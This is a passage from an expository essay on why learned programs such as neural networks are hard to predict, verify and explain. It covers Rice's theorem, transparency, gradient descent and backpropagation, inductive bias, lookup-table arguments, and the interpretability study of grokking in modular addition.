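The proof turns any such method into a test for whether programs stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether a program doubles every number it receives. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, we can write a new program Q that runs P on x, discards the result, and then doubles the number Q was given. Q doubles every number if P stops on x, and otherwise never reaches the doubling step. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x, without anyone running Q. Turing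 showed that no method can reveal this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. Similar constructions work for other kinds of behaviour.

This inability is one of principle, but it applies to a single method meant to work for all programs. Someone studying one particular program may do much better. Anyone can see, for example, that the temperature converter outputs 1.8C + 32 for every C. Engineers have written compilers and the core of an operating system with computer-checked proofs that they meet their specifications. Automatic tools can also give correct answers about many programs if they are allowed to return "don't know" for the rest.

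*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Rice's theorem among the proven limits on deduction and concludes that such limits rule out 100% guarantees of security. This is true of a general method for issuing guarantees, but too strong if it means that no particular program can have one. The paper is more careful about explanation. It marks the claim that advanced AI is unexplainable as unproven, because the argument for it treats an explanation as a kind of proof.

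Rice's theorem does not apply to a network of fixed size. Such a network does a fixed number of calculations and stops, and it can receive only finitely many different inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice there are too many. Networks that read handwritten digits commonly work on images of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, and there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ such images. The theorem does apply to a network that can write to an unlimited external memory, because the two together can run any program.

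### Checking every step of a run

Creel quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of "epistemic opacity" from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowing its results. By this definition, a process can be opaque to one person but not to another, and it can stop being opaque.

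In 2004 Humphreys argued that scientific simulations run too fast for people to follow in detail, but that one would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel answers that speed doesn't prevent understanding. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a person can understand it afterwards from the code and a record of the run. Some programs are still too long to follow, since examining every step would take more than a lifetime.

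One of the networks in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, two layers of 32 neurons and 10 outputs, with about 26,000 weights in total. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 73 hours to process one image. For a language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, the same person would need more than 30,000 years per token.

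This is clearly a practical inability, and computers largely make up for it by repeating the arithmetic and storing every intermediate result. But Creel points out that even a complete check would leave out how the steps work together and how much each of them contributed. Someone who had checked all 26,000 multiplications would know that the network had carried out its instructions correctly, but not why those weights let it recognise a seven.

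Creel divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any of them without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover this by studying the code.

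Written programs can lack all three. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, calculated the same model with two standard software packages that people had written line by line. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the learned one. The makers of a network know the first and can trace every neuron's response to an image, but they lack what she calls functional transparency, because they do not know how the learned algorithm classifies the image.

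In a passage Creel quotes, Jenna Burrell attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this as a variant of Humphreys's opacity. Burrell's account seems closer to Creel's view, since slowing a calculation down would not reduce the mismatch.

### Explaining why a program works

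An explanation of a program has to be much shorter than the program, or it would be no easier to understand. Thomas Seiller (2026) makes this idea precise in *Mathematical Informatics* and derives a result from it.

Seiller defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of points and arrows. The points are stages of the work, and each arrow is labeled with an operation. A program implements the algorithm if it can be made by replacing each arrow with code for its operation. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. One diagram treats "find the remainder" as a single operation. A more detailed diagram breaks it into repeated subtraction, as in 48 − 18 − 18 = 12. Every program that implements the detailed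 diagram also implements the simpler one, but a program that finds remainders in another way implements only the simpler one.

By this definition, the complete list of a network's weights already describes an algorithm. Seiller considers such a description uninformative, because people expect to be able to understand an algorithm and pass it on, so he also requires the algorithm to be succinct. He chooses a function f for which f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows, such as the square root. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size f(n) or less. If f is the square root, a program of a million symbols would need a description of at most a thousand.

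Seiller then proves, by counting, that the share of programs of size n with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. If every string of bits is a program, there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits but only 2,047 strings of 10 bits or fewer. If each short string describes one program, nearly all the 100-bit programs have no short description, and the imbalance gets worse as programs get longer.

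The result assumes that the allowed length of a description grows more slowly than the length of the program, and that a fixed procedure turns each description into one program. The first assumption hardly matters, since the counting would work even if descriptions could be half as long as programs. Seiller mentions the fixed procedure when he explains the idea but leaves it out of the definition. The theorem fails without it, because every program implements a diagram with a single arrow labelled "do the whole task", with the entire program taking the arrow's place.

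Once the procedure is fixed, however, a succinct algorithm must contain enough information to rebuild the program exactly, which most explanations do not. If two networks do the same job and differ only in the last digits of their weights, one good explanation could cover both, but nobody could use it to rebuild either one exactly. Seiller himself suggests that future work should measure how closely a program approximates an algorithm.

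A result about most programs may also have little bearing on trained ones. The count gives equal weight to every program of a given size, and nearly all of them do nothing useful. Gradient descent does not choose weights at random, any more than writers choose letters at random. Seiller applies his result only to "generic parameter configurations" and leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms. Selection for low loss does not ensure that they do. For example, if a network has learned the birthdays of ten thousand people, no short description could contain them all.

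A short program can still be hard to explain. The Collatz program is four lines long, but nobody can explain why it always seems to reach 1. The code that trains a neural network can also be short. According to *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though the trained network has millions of weights. The paper argues that, for now, people understand such networks best through the rules by which they develop and learn. But those rules do not explain why one weight helps the network recognise a cat and another a car.

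*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much of a task people can put into words. OpenAI's language model Astra had to write a network's weights directly, in one reply, without tools or training. Its networks did well at simple video games, where a few rules such as "track the ball and move under it" are enough. They did much worse on handwritten digits, recognising between 74% and 86% of 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of 9s. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0% right overall, and a trained network with the same layout gets 96.7%.

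A one-sentence method, with averages taken from the data, accounts for 82.0%. The trained network's advantage over it depends on details that nobody had to put into words. The experiment does not rule out a short description of these details. Astra saw no images and had only one attempt, and someone who studied the trained network might still find a rule.

Hill also argues that the description might need concepts people do not have. A network that recognises dogs may not use a wet nose or ears, and people may go by the tilt of the head or the way a dog walks without realising it. Hill concludes that looking for neurons with a recognisable meaning is misguided. That goes too far, because people can learn new concepts, and experiments can test whether a particular neuron responds to something they can name.

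### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Two chess programs show which of these inabilities come from learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success partly to its search through possible moves, which ran on many chips at once, and partly to a complex function for scoring positions. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, also searches moves and scores positions. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, a network architecture and a search method, and the network learned to score positions from games the program played against itself.

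Either program would easily beat the people who made it. They differ mainly in the last row of this table.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its move without running it | Only in simple positions | Only in simple positions |
| Vouching for its play in every position | Its moves will be legal, but not always good | Its moves will be legal, but not always good |
| Checking every step by hand | Hopeless, at about 200 million positions a second | Hopeless, with fewer positions but a large network calculation for each |
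| Explaining why it scores a position as it does | Largely possible, rule by rule | Its makers wrote no rules that would explain the score |

Deep Blue's team tried to build every consideration they found in chess books into the machine, and added others to correct known weaknesses of chess computers. A typical rule gives credit for a rook on an open file, a column without pawns, because the rook can move freely along it. The team tuned some of the values automatically, but for most of the scoring rules, somebody could still say why the rule was there. Samuel's checkers program was in between, because he had chosen its features for a reason but had not chosen its weights.

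AlphaZero's makers could explain its search as well as Deep Blue's makers could explain theirs, and they could say why they had chosen the architecture and the training method. But they had written no rule that explained why the network scored one position above another.

### Reasons that nobody held

Even a program written by hand can be unpredictable, too long to check, or impossible to vouch for on every input. A learned program differs in that nobody ever knew the reasons for its parts. Turing described the teacher of a learning machine as being in this position, largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil.

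Written software can also be hard to follow. Creel describes climate models that grew over many years as scientists added parts and made them fit together with "kludges", local fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory. A kludge may be as hard to justify as a weight in a network, but the programmer who added it usually knew what problem it was meant to fix. If she has retired, her colleagues may be able to ask her about it, or remove it and see what breaks.

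Reasons are useful even when they are wrong, because people can find the mistake and correct it. A chess master who disagrees with one of Deep Blue's rules can say so before the machine plays a game, and the team can change that rule and leave the others alone. The master can't correct AlphaZero this way, because none of its weights can be read individually as a claim about chess.

There may be a reason a trained network works as it does, even if nobody had it in mind. Nobody designed the heart, but William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that it pumps blood around the body. Researchers can likewise try to discover what the parts of a trained network do, and they have succeeded for some parts. This research is often unnecessary for a written program, because the programmer can explain what each part does.

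## How gradient descent produces a program

Gradient descent sets the weights of a trained network, so nobody chooses them one by one. We need to explain how it does this, and how a list of weights can be a program when it contains nothing like the "if" and "while" of ordinary code.

### Weights as instructions

A network with fixed weights carries out a series of steps on its input, one for each layer, and the weights decide what each step does. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first layer has two neurons:

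h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the two neurons' values, and the table shows it for three choices of output weights.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ | 1·h₁ − 1·h₂ | 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
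| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same architecture computes "both" with the first choice of weights, "at least one" with the second, and "exactly one" with the third. Changing a weight turns one program into another, much as editing a line of code does. The code that runs the network is like an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in some language, and the weights are like those instructions.

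This language has no loops, so a network with 100 layers passes every input through those layers once, whether the question is easy or hard. The Collatz program, by contrast, repeats its lines as many times as the starting number requires.

Language models get round this limit by writing text before their answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model adds each token it produces to the input and runs again, so this text gives it extra steps and a memory. To work out the Collatz sequence from 27, for example, a model can write 82, 41, 124 and so on, so that each run has only one easy calculation to do.

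### What a transformer can express

How much the extra text adds depends on its length. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove limits on which yes-or-no problems a transformer can solve, based on the number of intermediate tokens relative to the length of the input.

Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the layers can grow wider. Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that TC⁰ leaves out some problems that look easy, such as tracking five cups through a long list of swaps, or telling whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. If they are right, no weights would let such a transformer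 solve these problems for inputs of every length.

Intermediate tokens help very little if their number grows only as the logarithm of n, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which they help at all. With about n tokens, a transformer can do whatever a finite-state machine can. Such a machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, which is enough for the cups. About n² tokens are enough for the one-way streets. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n.

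The positive results rest on Merrill and Sabharwal's method for building a transformer that simulates any given Turing machine, the idealised computer Turing used to define computation. The transformer uses one token for each step of the machine, and it retrieves what the machine last wrote in a given place by looking up the matching token among its own earlier ones. The construction assumes an idealised form of this lookup, a slightly modified layer design, and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. The limits on what transformers can do hold without the idealised lookup or the modified layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

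All of this shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof sets them by hand and gives no reason to think that training would find them. For some functions that a network can express, gradient descent cannot find the weights in practice.

### One training step

The smallest network that shows how training works has one neuron and two weights:

y = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · x)

Suppose the only training example has input x = 2 and target 6, and both weights start at 1. The neuron's output h is max(0, 2) = 2, and the network's output y is 1 · 2 = 2. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 6)², which is 8.

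To lower the loss, the learning algorithm needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. These rates of change, one for each weight, make up the gradient. The chain rule of calculus finds each of them by multiplying the effects along the path from the weight to the loss:

- If y rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate y − 6 = −4.
- If w₂ rises, y changes at the rate h = 2. The gradient for w₂ is therefore −4 · 2 = −8.
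- If w₁ rises, h changes at the rate x = 2, and y changes with h at the rate w₂ = 1. The gradient for w₁ is therefore −4 · 1 · 2 = −8.

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, each weight goes up by 0.05 · 8 = 0.4, to 1.4. The output becomes 1.4 · 1.4 · 2 = 3.92, and the loss falls to about 2.16.

The loss would have fallen to 1.6 if the gradient had stayed constant. But the gradient changes as soon as the weights move, which is why training takes many small steps instead of one big one. A second step brings both weights to about 1.69 and the loss to 0.04, and a third brings the loss to 0.001. With a step size of 0.5, the first step would take both weights to 5 and raise the loss to 968. The second would take both weights to −215, where the neuron gives 0, both gradients are 0, and no further step changes anything.

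The rule is the same for every weight w in a network of any size:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, L is the loss, and ∂L/∂w is the gradient for that weight. Developers of large networks usually calculate L on a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Many also use an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step for each weight to its recent gradients.

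### Backpropagation

A simple way to measure the effect of a weight is to change it slightly, run the network again and see how the loss changes. Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), described improving a machine's settings this way, one at a time, and called it hill-climbing. He thought its great virtue was that the effort grows only in proportion to the number of settings. But a network with 100 billion weights would need 100 billion runs before the first step.

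Backpropagation, which spread in the 1980s, calculates every gradient from a single run by working backwards from the loss. In the example, both gradients used the same number, −4, which the algorithm needs to calculate only once. Every neuron in a deep network has a number like this, the rate at which the loss changes with that neuron's output. The algorithm calculates these rates for the last layer first, uses them to calculate the rates for the layer before, and continues back to the first layer.

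A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so running it takes a million multiplications. Going backwards takes another million to pass the rates to the previous layer, and a million more to turn them into gradients for the weights. A full training step therefore takes about three times as much computation as a run, whether the network has a thousand weights or a hundred billion. It also needs more memory, because the algorithm has to keep the neurons' outputs from the forward run.

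Minsky called Ashby's difficulty of finding out which part of an attempt helped the "credit-assignment problem". Backpropagation solves it for every weight at once, but only for tiny changes, and only if the loss varies smoothly with the weights.

### Trial and error with instructions

Ordinary code doesn't vary smoothly, so it has no gradient to follow. For example, no instruction is 1% of the way from "add" to "multiply". In the summer of 1957 R. M. Friedberg, then a medical student at Harvard, tried to make a computer learn such programs anyway. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1958 that he wanted a machine "that can do things without being told precisely how", because the alternative was to reduce every human activity to an exact science first.

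Friedberg simulated a very simple computer on an IBM 704 and had it run randomly generated programs of 64 instructions. It recorded whether each run gave the right result. Friedberg explained in his first paper, in 1958, that the procedure chose for each place in the program the instruction that had most often been there in successful runs. One task was to read two bits from memory, determine whether both were 1, and store the answer in an assigned place. The little network above does this with one neuron.

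The machine did learn a few tasks of this sort, but Minsky reports that it took about a thousand times as long as drawing new programs at random would have. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) reports several hundred thousand errors before the first success and calls the technique far from a feasible way to program a computer.

Minsky gave two explanations for the poor results of Friedberg's machine. The first is that a small change to a program usually makes no difference to its score, and occasionally makes a large one. He called this the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills, because small steps on level ground don't show a climber which way to go. Friedberg's machine changed one instruction at a time, which nearly always left a broken program broken. The second is credit assignment. An instruction that stores a result is worthless until another instruction has computed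 it, so credit belongs to groups of instructions, but Friedberg's method assigned it to single ones.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to repair the method. They changed how the machine generated and scored its programs and gave it some useful instructions to start with, after which it did only a little worse than chance. Machines run without the scoring did worse, so they concluded that scoring individual instructions can help. Minsky objected that each improvement had merely made the search more random and so brought it closer to chance. The comparison suggests that the scores carried some information, but Minsky's objection matters more, because a learning method that does worse than guessing is useless. The paper's clear successes came from breaking a problem into parts and solving them in order, without scoring instructions.

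A neural network avoids both difficulties. A small change to a weight changes the output only slightly, and backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the loss. Training also needs a loss that reflects small improvements. A language model's loss falls slightly when it raises the probability of the correct next token from 10% to 11%, whereas Friedberg's program was either right or wrong. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) argues that this requirement gets too little attention. In his view, faster hardware and more data would have achieved little if researchers had not found ways to turn language, image generation and games into problems with graded, corrective feedback.

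Minsky wrote that people rarely solve a tricky problem through steady improvement, and he doubted that any one simple mechanism of this kind would produce an efficient and general problem-solver. The problems he described had "mesas", flat regions where small changes to a program don't affect its performance. People have since learned to choose architectures and losses so that small changes to the parameters do affect the loss, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

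### Evolving programs that people can read

Trial and error with instructions works better if the computer tries enough of them and keeps a population of candidates. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used this method to search for learning algorithms. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. The building blocks were 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a list of numbers by a single number, and the researchers deliberately left out derivatives.

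The search started from a population of programs. In each cycle it discarded the oldest program, picked a few others at random, copied the best of those, and made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction or altering an argument. Even when the task was to fit a straight-line relation and only the necessary operations were available, random search found about one acceptable program in ten million. The evolutionary search was five times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

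In one experiment, Real and colleagues used evolution to find programs that could reproduce the outputs of small networks with random weights. These networks had the same form as the worked example but took eight inputs. When the researchers scored candidates on one network's data, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into its code. They then scored candidates on a hundred networks with different weights. No fixed set of weights could do well on this test, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent, including backpropagation. The researchers had helped this search by allowing only the operations such a program needs and by fixing the length of each part.

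A larger search without these aids ran for five days on 10,000 processes. The best algorithm it evolved scored 84.1% at telling two kinds of tiny photographs apart, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear method. The evolved algorithm used gradients too, along with some tricks researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the inputs.

The results were lines of code, but to understand them Real and colleagues still had to strip out redundant instructions, look for recurring snippets, and test what happened without those snippets. When the task involved ten kinds of image instead of two, 24 of 30 searches produced an algorithm that set its own step size from the average of its weights, while none of the 30 comparison searches did. The researchers wrote that they did not know why.

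DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces the random changes with suggestions from a trained language model. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and provides a second program that scores the results. The system gives the language model earlier versions with their scores, and the model proposes edits. The system then runs the new versions and keeps the promising ones for later rounds. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Other groups have since built open-source systems with the same design, including OpenEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve.

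These systems largely avoid Friedberg's difficulty because the language model has learned, from a great deal of human code, which changes are likely to make sense. The programs they produce are also easier to follow than AutoML-Zero's because the model writes code in a human style. The systems still depend on gradient descent, which is how the model learned to write code. They suit tasks that a program of ordinary length can do. Nobody has found such a program for recognising faces or continuing a conversation, and training a network remains the way to get a program that does either.

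### The comparison with natural selection

AutoML-Zero explicitly borrows from biology, and many people also describe gradient descent in biological terms. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls natural selection "basically the same process as gradient descent" in *AI is found, not designed*. She argues that engineers design a search for minds rather than the minds themselves.

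In one simple model, evolution by mutation and selection agrees with gradient descent on average. Take a network and make a mutant by adding a small random number to every weight. If the mutant has a lower loss, it replaces the original. If its loss is higher by d, it replaces the original with probability e^(−βd), where β measures how harsh the selection is. Mutations that raise the loss therefore survive slightly less often than the opposite mutations, which lower it. Over many mutations, the weights drift in the direction gradient descent would have taken, with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of the change to each weight. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, also describe an equivalence that holds in a limit.

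Natural selection agrees with gradient descent only when mutations are very small, and even then only on average, with a lot of noise. In a network with a billion weights, typically only about one part in 32,000 of a random mutation's length lies along the gradient. Backpropagation finds the exact gradient for a batch of examples with about as much computation as three runs of the network. Natural selection has no equivalent, but unlike gradient descent, it can work on a whole population, combine genes from two parents, duplicate a gene in one step, and work where fitness doesn't change smoothly.

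Evolution and gradient descent may also produce different kinds of thing. Replying to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. On this view, the cat's genes set up a brain that learns, and the cat learns most of what it knows after birth. Byrnes notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give such learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, the nearest counterpart of evolution is the AutoML-Zero experiment with a hundred networks, or the work of researchers who try out architectures and learning algorithms. A single training run would be more like one animal's life.

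Elmore's "basically the same" is therefore too strong, but natural selection and training do both favour changes that help now, regardless of what those changes lead to later. It is a separate question whether natural selection's success in producing brains is a reason to expect similar success from training.

Her picture of a search through all possible minds also needs qualifying, because a training run follows one path from one starting point and doesn't survey all the possible settings. With a large model, training usually ends when the planned amount of computing has been used up, rather than at a point where every small change to the settings would increase the error.

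### Many programs fit the same data

The worked example ends with both weights near 1.73, the square root of 3. They are equal because training started from equal weights. Any two positive weights whose product is 3, such as 0.5 and 6, would fit just as well, since the network would still triple a positive input and turn a negative one into 0.

Adding one neuron changes that:

y = w₂ · max(0, w₁ · x) + w₄ · max(0, w₃ · x)

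Let w₃ start at −1 and w₄ at 1. For the training input, x = 2, the new neuron gives 0 and the gradients for w₃ and w₄ are 0, so training leaves them unchanged and otherwise goes exactly as before. The finished network turns 2 into 6, as it should, and turns −2 into 2. If w₄ had started at −3, the network would fit the training data equally well, but it would triple every number, turning −2 into −6.

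A learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. In this example the solution depends on the starting point, but it can also depend on the optimiser. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Here it would slowly bring w₃ and w₄ to 0, so the network would output 0 for an input of −2. The architecture also affects which solution is learned. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about cats on the left of a picture also works on the right.

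Large networks have far more freedom than this one. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) gave training images random labels and found that standard networks could still learn every label. The networks must have memorized the labels, because there was no rule to find. Yet networks of the same kind do well on new images when trained on the correct labels. Since the architecture allows both outcomes, something else must make the useful one more likely.

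One proposal is that networks are biased towards simple functions. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) repeatedly set the weights of a small network at random and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven bits it computed. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Some came up many times, and their lists of outputs tended to compress well. If most of the possible weight settings produce simple functions, any method that finds weights to fit the data will probably find a simple function.

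In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks need gradient descent to do well on new cases. On small problems, they guessed weights at random until the network fitted the training data. These networks did about as well on new cases as networks trained by gradient descent. This suggests that much of the ability to generalize comes from the architecture, and that gradient descent adds less than its role in training might imply. Random guessing would take far too long for a large network, so nobody has been able to check the result at the size of a language model.

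Other experiments show that the preference for simple functions depends on choices people make. Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that untrained networks built with the function max(0, x) tended to compute simple functions, while some other nonlinear functions made networks tend to compute complicated ones. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones. These networks fitted the correct labels perfectly but did much worse on new images than networks trained from ordinary starting weights.

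"Simple" also has no single meaning. A line of code can check whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, but gradient descent may fail to learn to do so. A simple function may also be the wrong one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) built data in which a simple feature and a more complicated one both predicted the answer, and the networks relied on the simple one alone. So the preference for simple functions is real for the usual designs and starting points, but it isn't a general law of learning, and it doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the rule its makers intended.

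### The choice that nobody sees

The makers of a network choose the loss, the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and they could also record every change to every weight. The complete explanation for each change would be that moving that weight in that direction would lower the loss on a certain batch of examples. But the algorithm never compares two functions that fit the data and selects one. The makers cannot watch training settle on one either, because they usually monitor the loss, which is the same for both functions.

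McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the versions learned from the same examples, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer differed. On new examples of the same kind, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then asked questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". One version got none of these right, and another got 66% right. Testing a single version only on examples like its training data would not have revealed which kind of program it was.

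## Whether training finds algorithms, rules of thumb or stored answers

How a learned program such as BERT handles new cases depends on whether training has found an algorithm, rules of thumb or stored answers. Multiplication illustrates these three broad possibilities.

- **Stored answers** are right for the cases in the store and useless elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12, which cannot answer 13 × 12.
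- **A rule of thumb** works for many new cases and fails where the pattern behind it stops. Someone may see that 13 × 12 is somewhere near 150 and ends in 6, because 3 × 2 is 6. That leaves 146 and 156, and a guess between them will sometimes be wrong.
- **An algorithm** is right for every case of the kind it covers, including cases nobody has tried, until it runs out of space or precision. Long multiplication gives 156, and it works just as well for numbers of fifty digits.

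Real programs mix algorithms, rules of thumb and stored answers. Long multiplication is an algorithm, but it relies on a stored table of single-digit products. A set of rules of thumb that covers every case is as reliable as an algorithm.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described his imaginary machine that converses using only stored answers. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the examiner's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers would have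 thought of any clever pun it made.

No list of test questions, however long, can rule out a machine that looks up stored answers by its answers alone, because a large enough table could contain a good answer to every question on the list.

Stored answers can be ruled out when a network is too small to hold them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Most of these are gibberish, but the number of meaningful conversations is still enormous. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of 100 sentences. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each can hold only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it replies sensibly to conversations from anywhere in that range, it cannot be looking up its replies.

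Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute the definition he was attacking, which treats intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. His conclusion still has critics. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that people need not think up every reply in the table. An automatic procedure could in principle convert a working program of a human mind into a table, and it would then be much less obvious that the table lacks intelligence.

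Neither reply is relevant to whether a real network is a lookup table. Block accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had made it. The open question is whether trained networks have such mechanisms.

The calculation about size rules out only a complete table of answers. A network could still store many answers and extend them to new questions with shallow rules of thumb, a sceptical view that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses. Nor does the calculation rule out a complete table for small tasks, where one would fit easily. In those cases, researchers have to examine the inside of the network to find out how it produces its answers.

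### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The most thoroughly studied case is addition on a clock face. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because 9 + 7 is 16 and the clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where 55 + 71 is 13 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

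There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible questions. The network had more than 200,000 weights, more than enough to store every answer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the questions and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training question right and nearly every test question wrong, as a program with stored answers would. It stayed that way for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training data. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

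To find out what had changed, Nanda and his colleagues examined the network's weights and neuron activity. They concluded that the network places each number on a circle, as a clock does, and adds angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. It therefore needs a way to get the cosine and sine of a sum from those of its parts, and trigonometry supplies one:

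cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

| | 9 o'clock | 7 o'clock | Result of the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 270° | 210° | 120°, or 4 o'clock |
| Cosine | 0 | −0.87 | 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5 |
| Sine | −1 | −0.5 | (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87 |

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. On a 12-hour clock, 4 scores 1 and 5 scores 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, a wrong answer one step away would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. To separate them more clearly, the network uses five circles at once. Each step of 1 goes 14/113 of the way round the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way round the others. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. If the five count equally, the right answer totals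 5, while the answer one step above or below it totals about −2.

The formula for the cosine shows up in the numbers. For the circle with steps of 14, the part of the network that should carry cos(a + b) was close to

44.6 cos a cos b − 43.6 sin a sin b

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite signs, and training produced coefficients very close to that. A multiple of cos(a + b) accounted for 93% of the variation in this quantity, and the fit was even better for the other circles.

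### Testing the account by intervention

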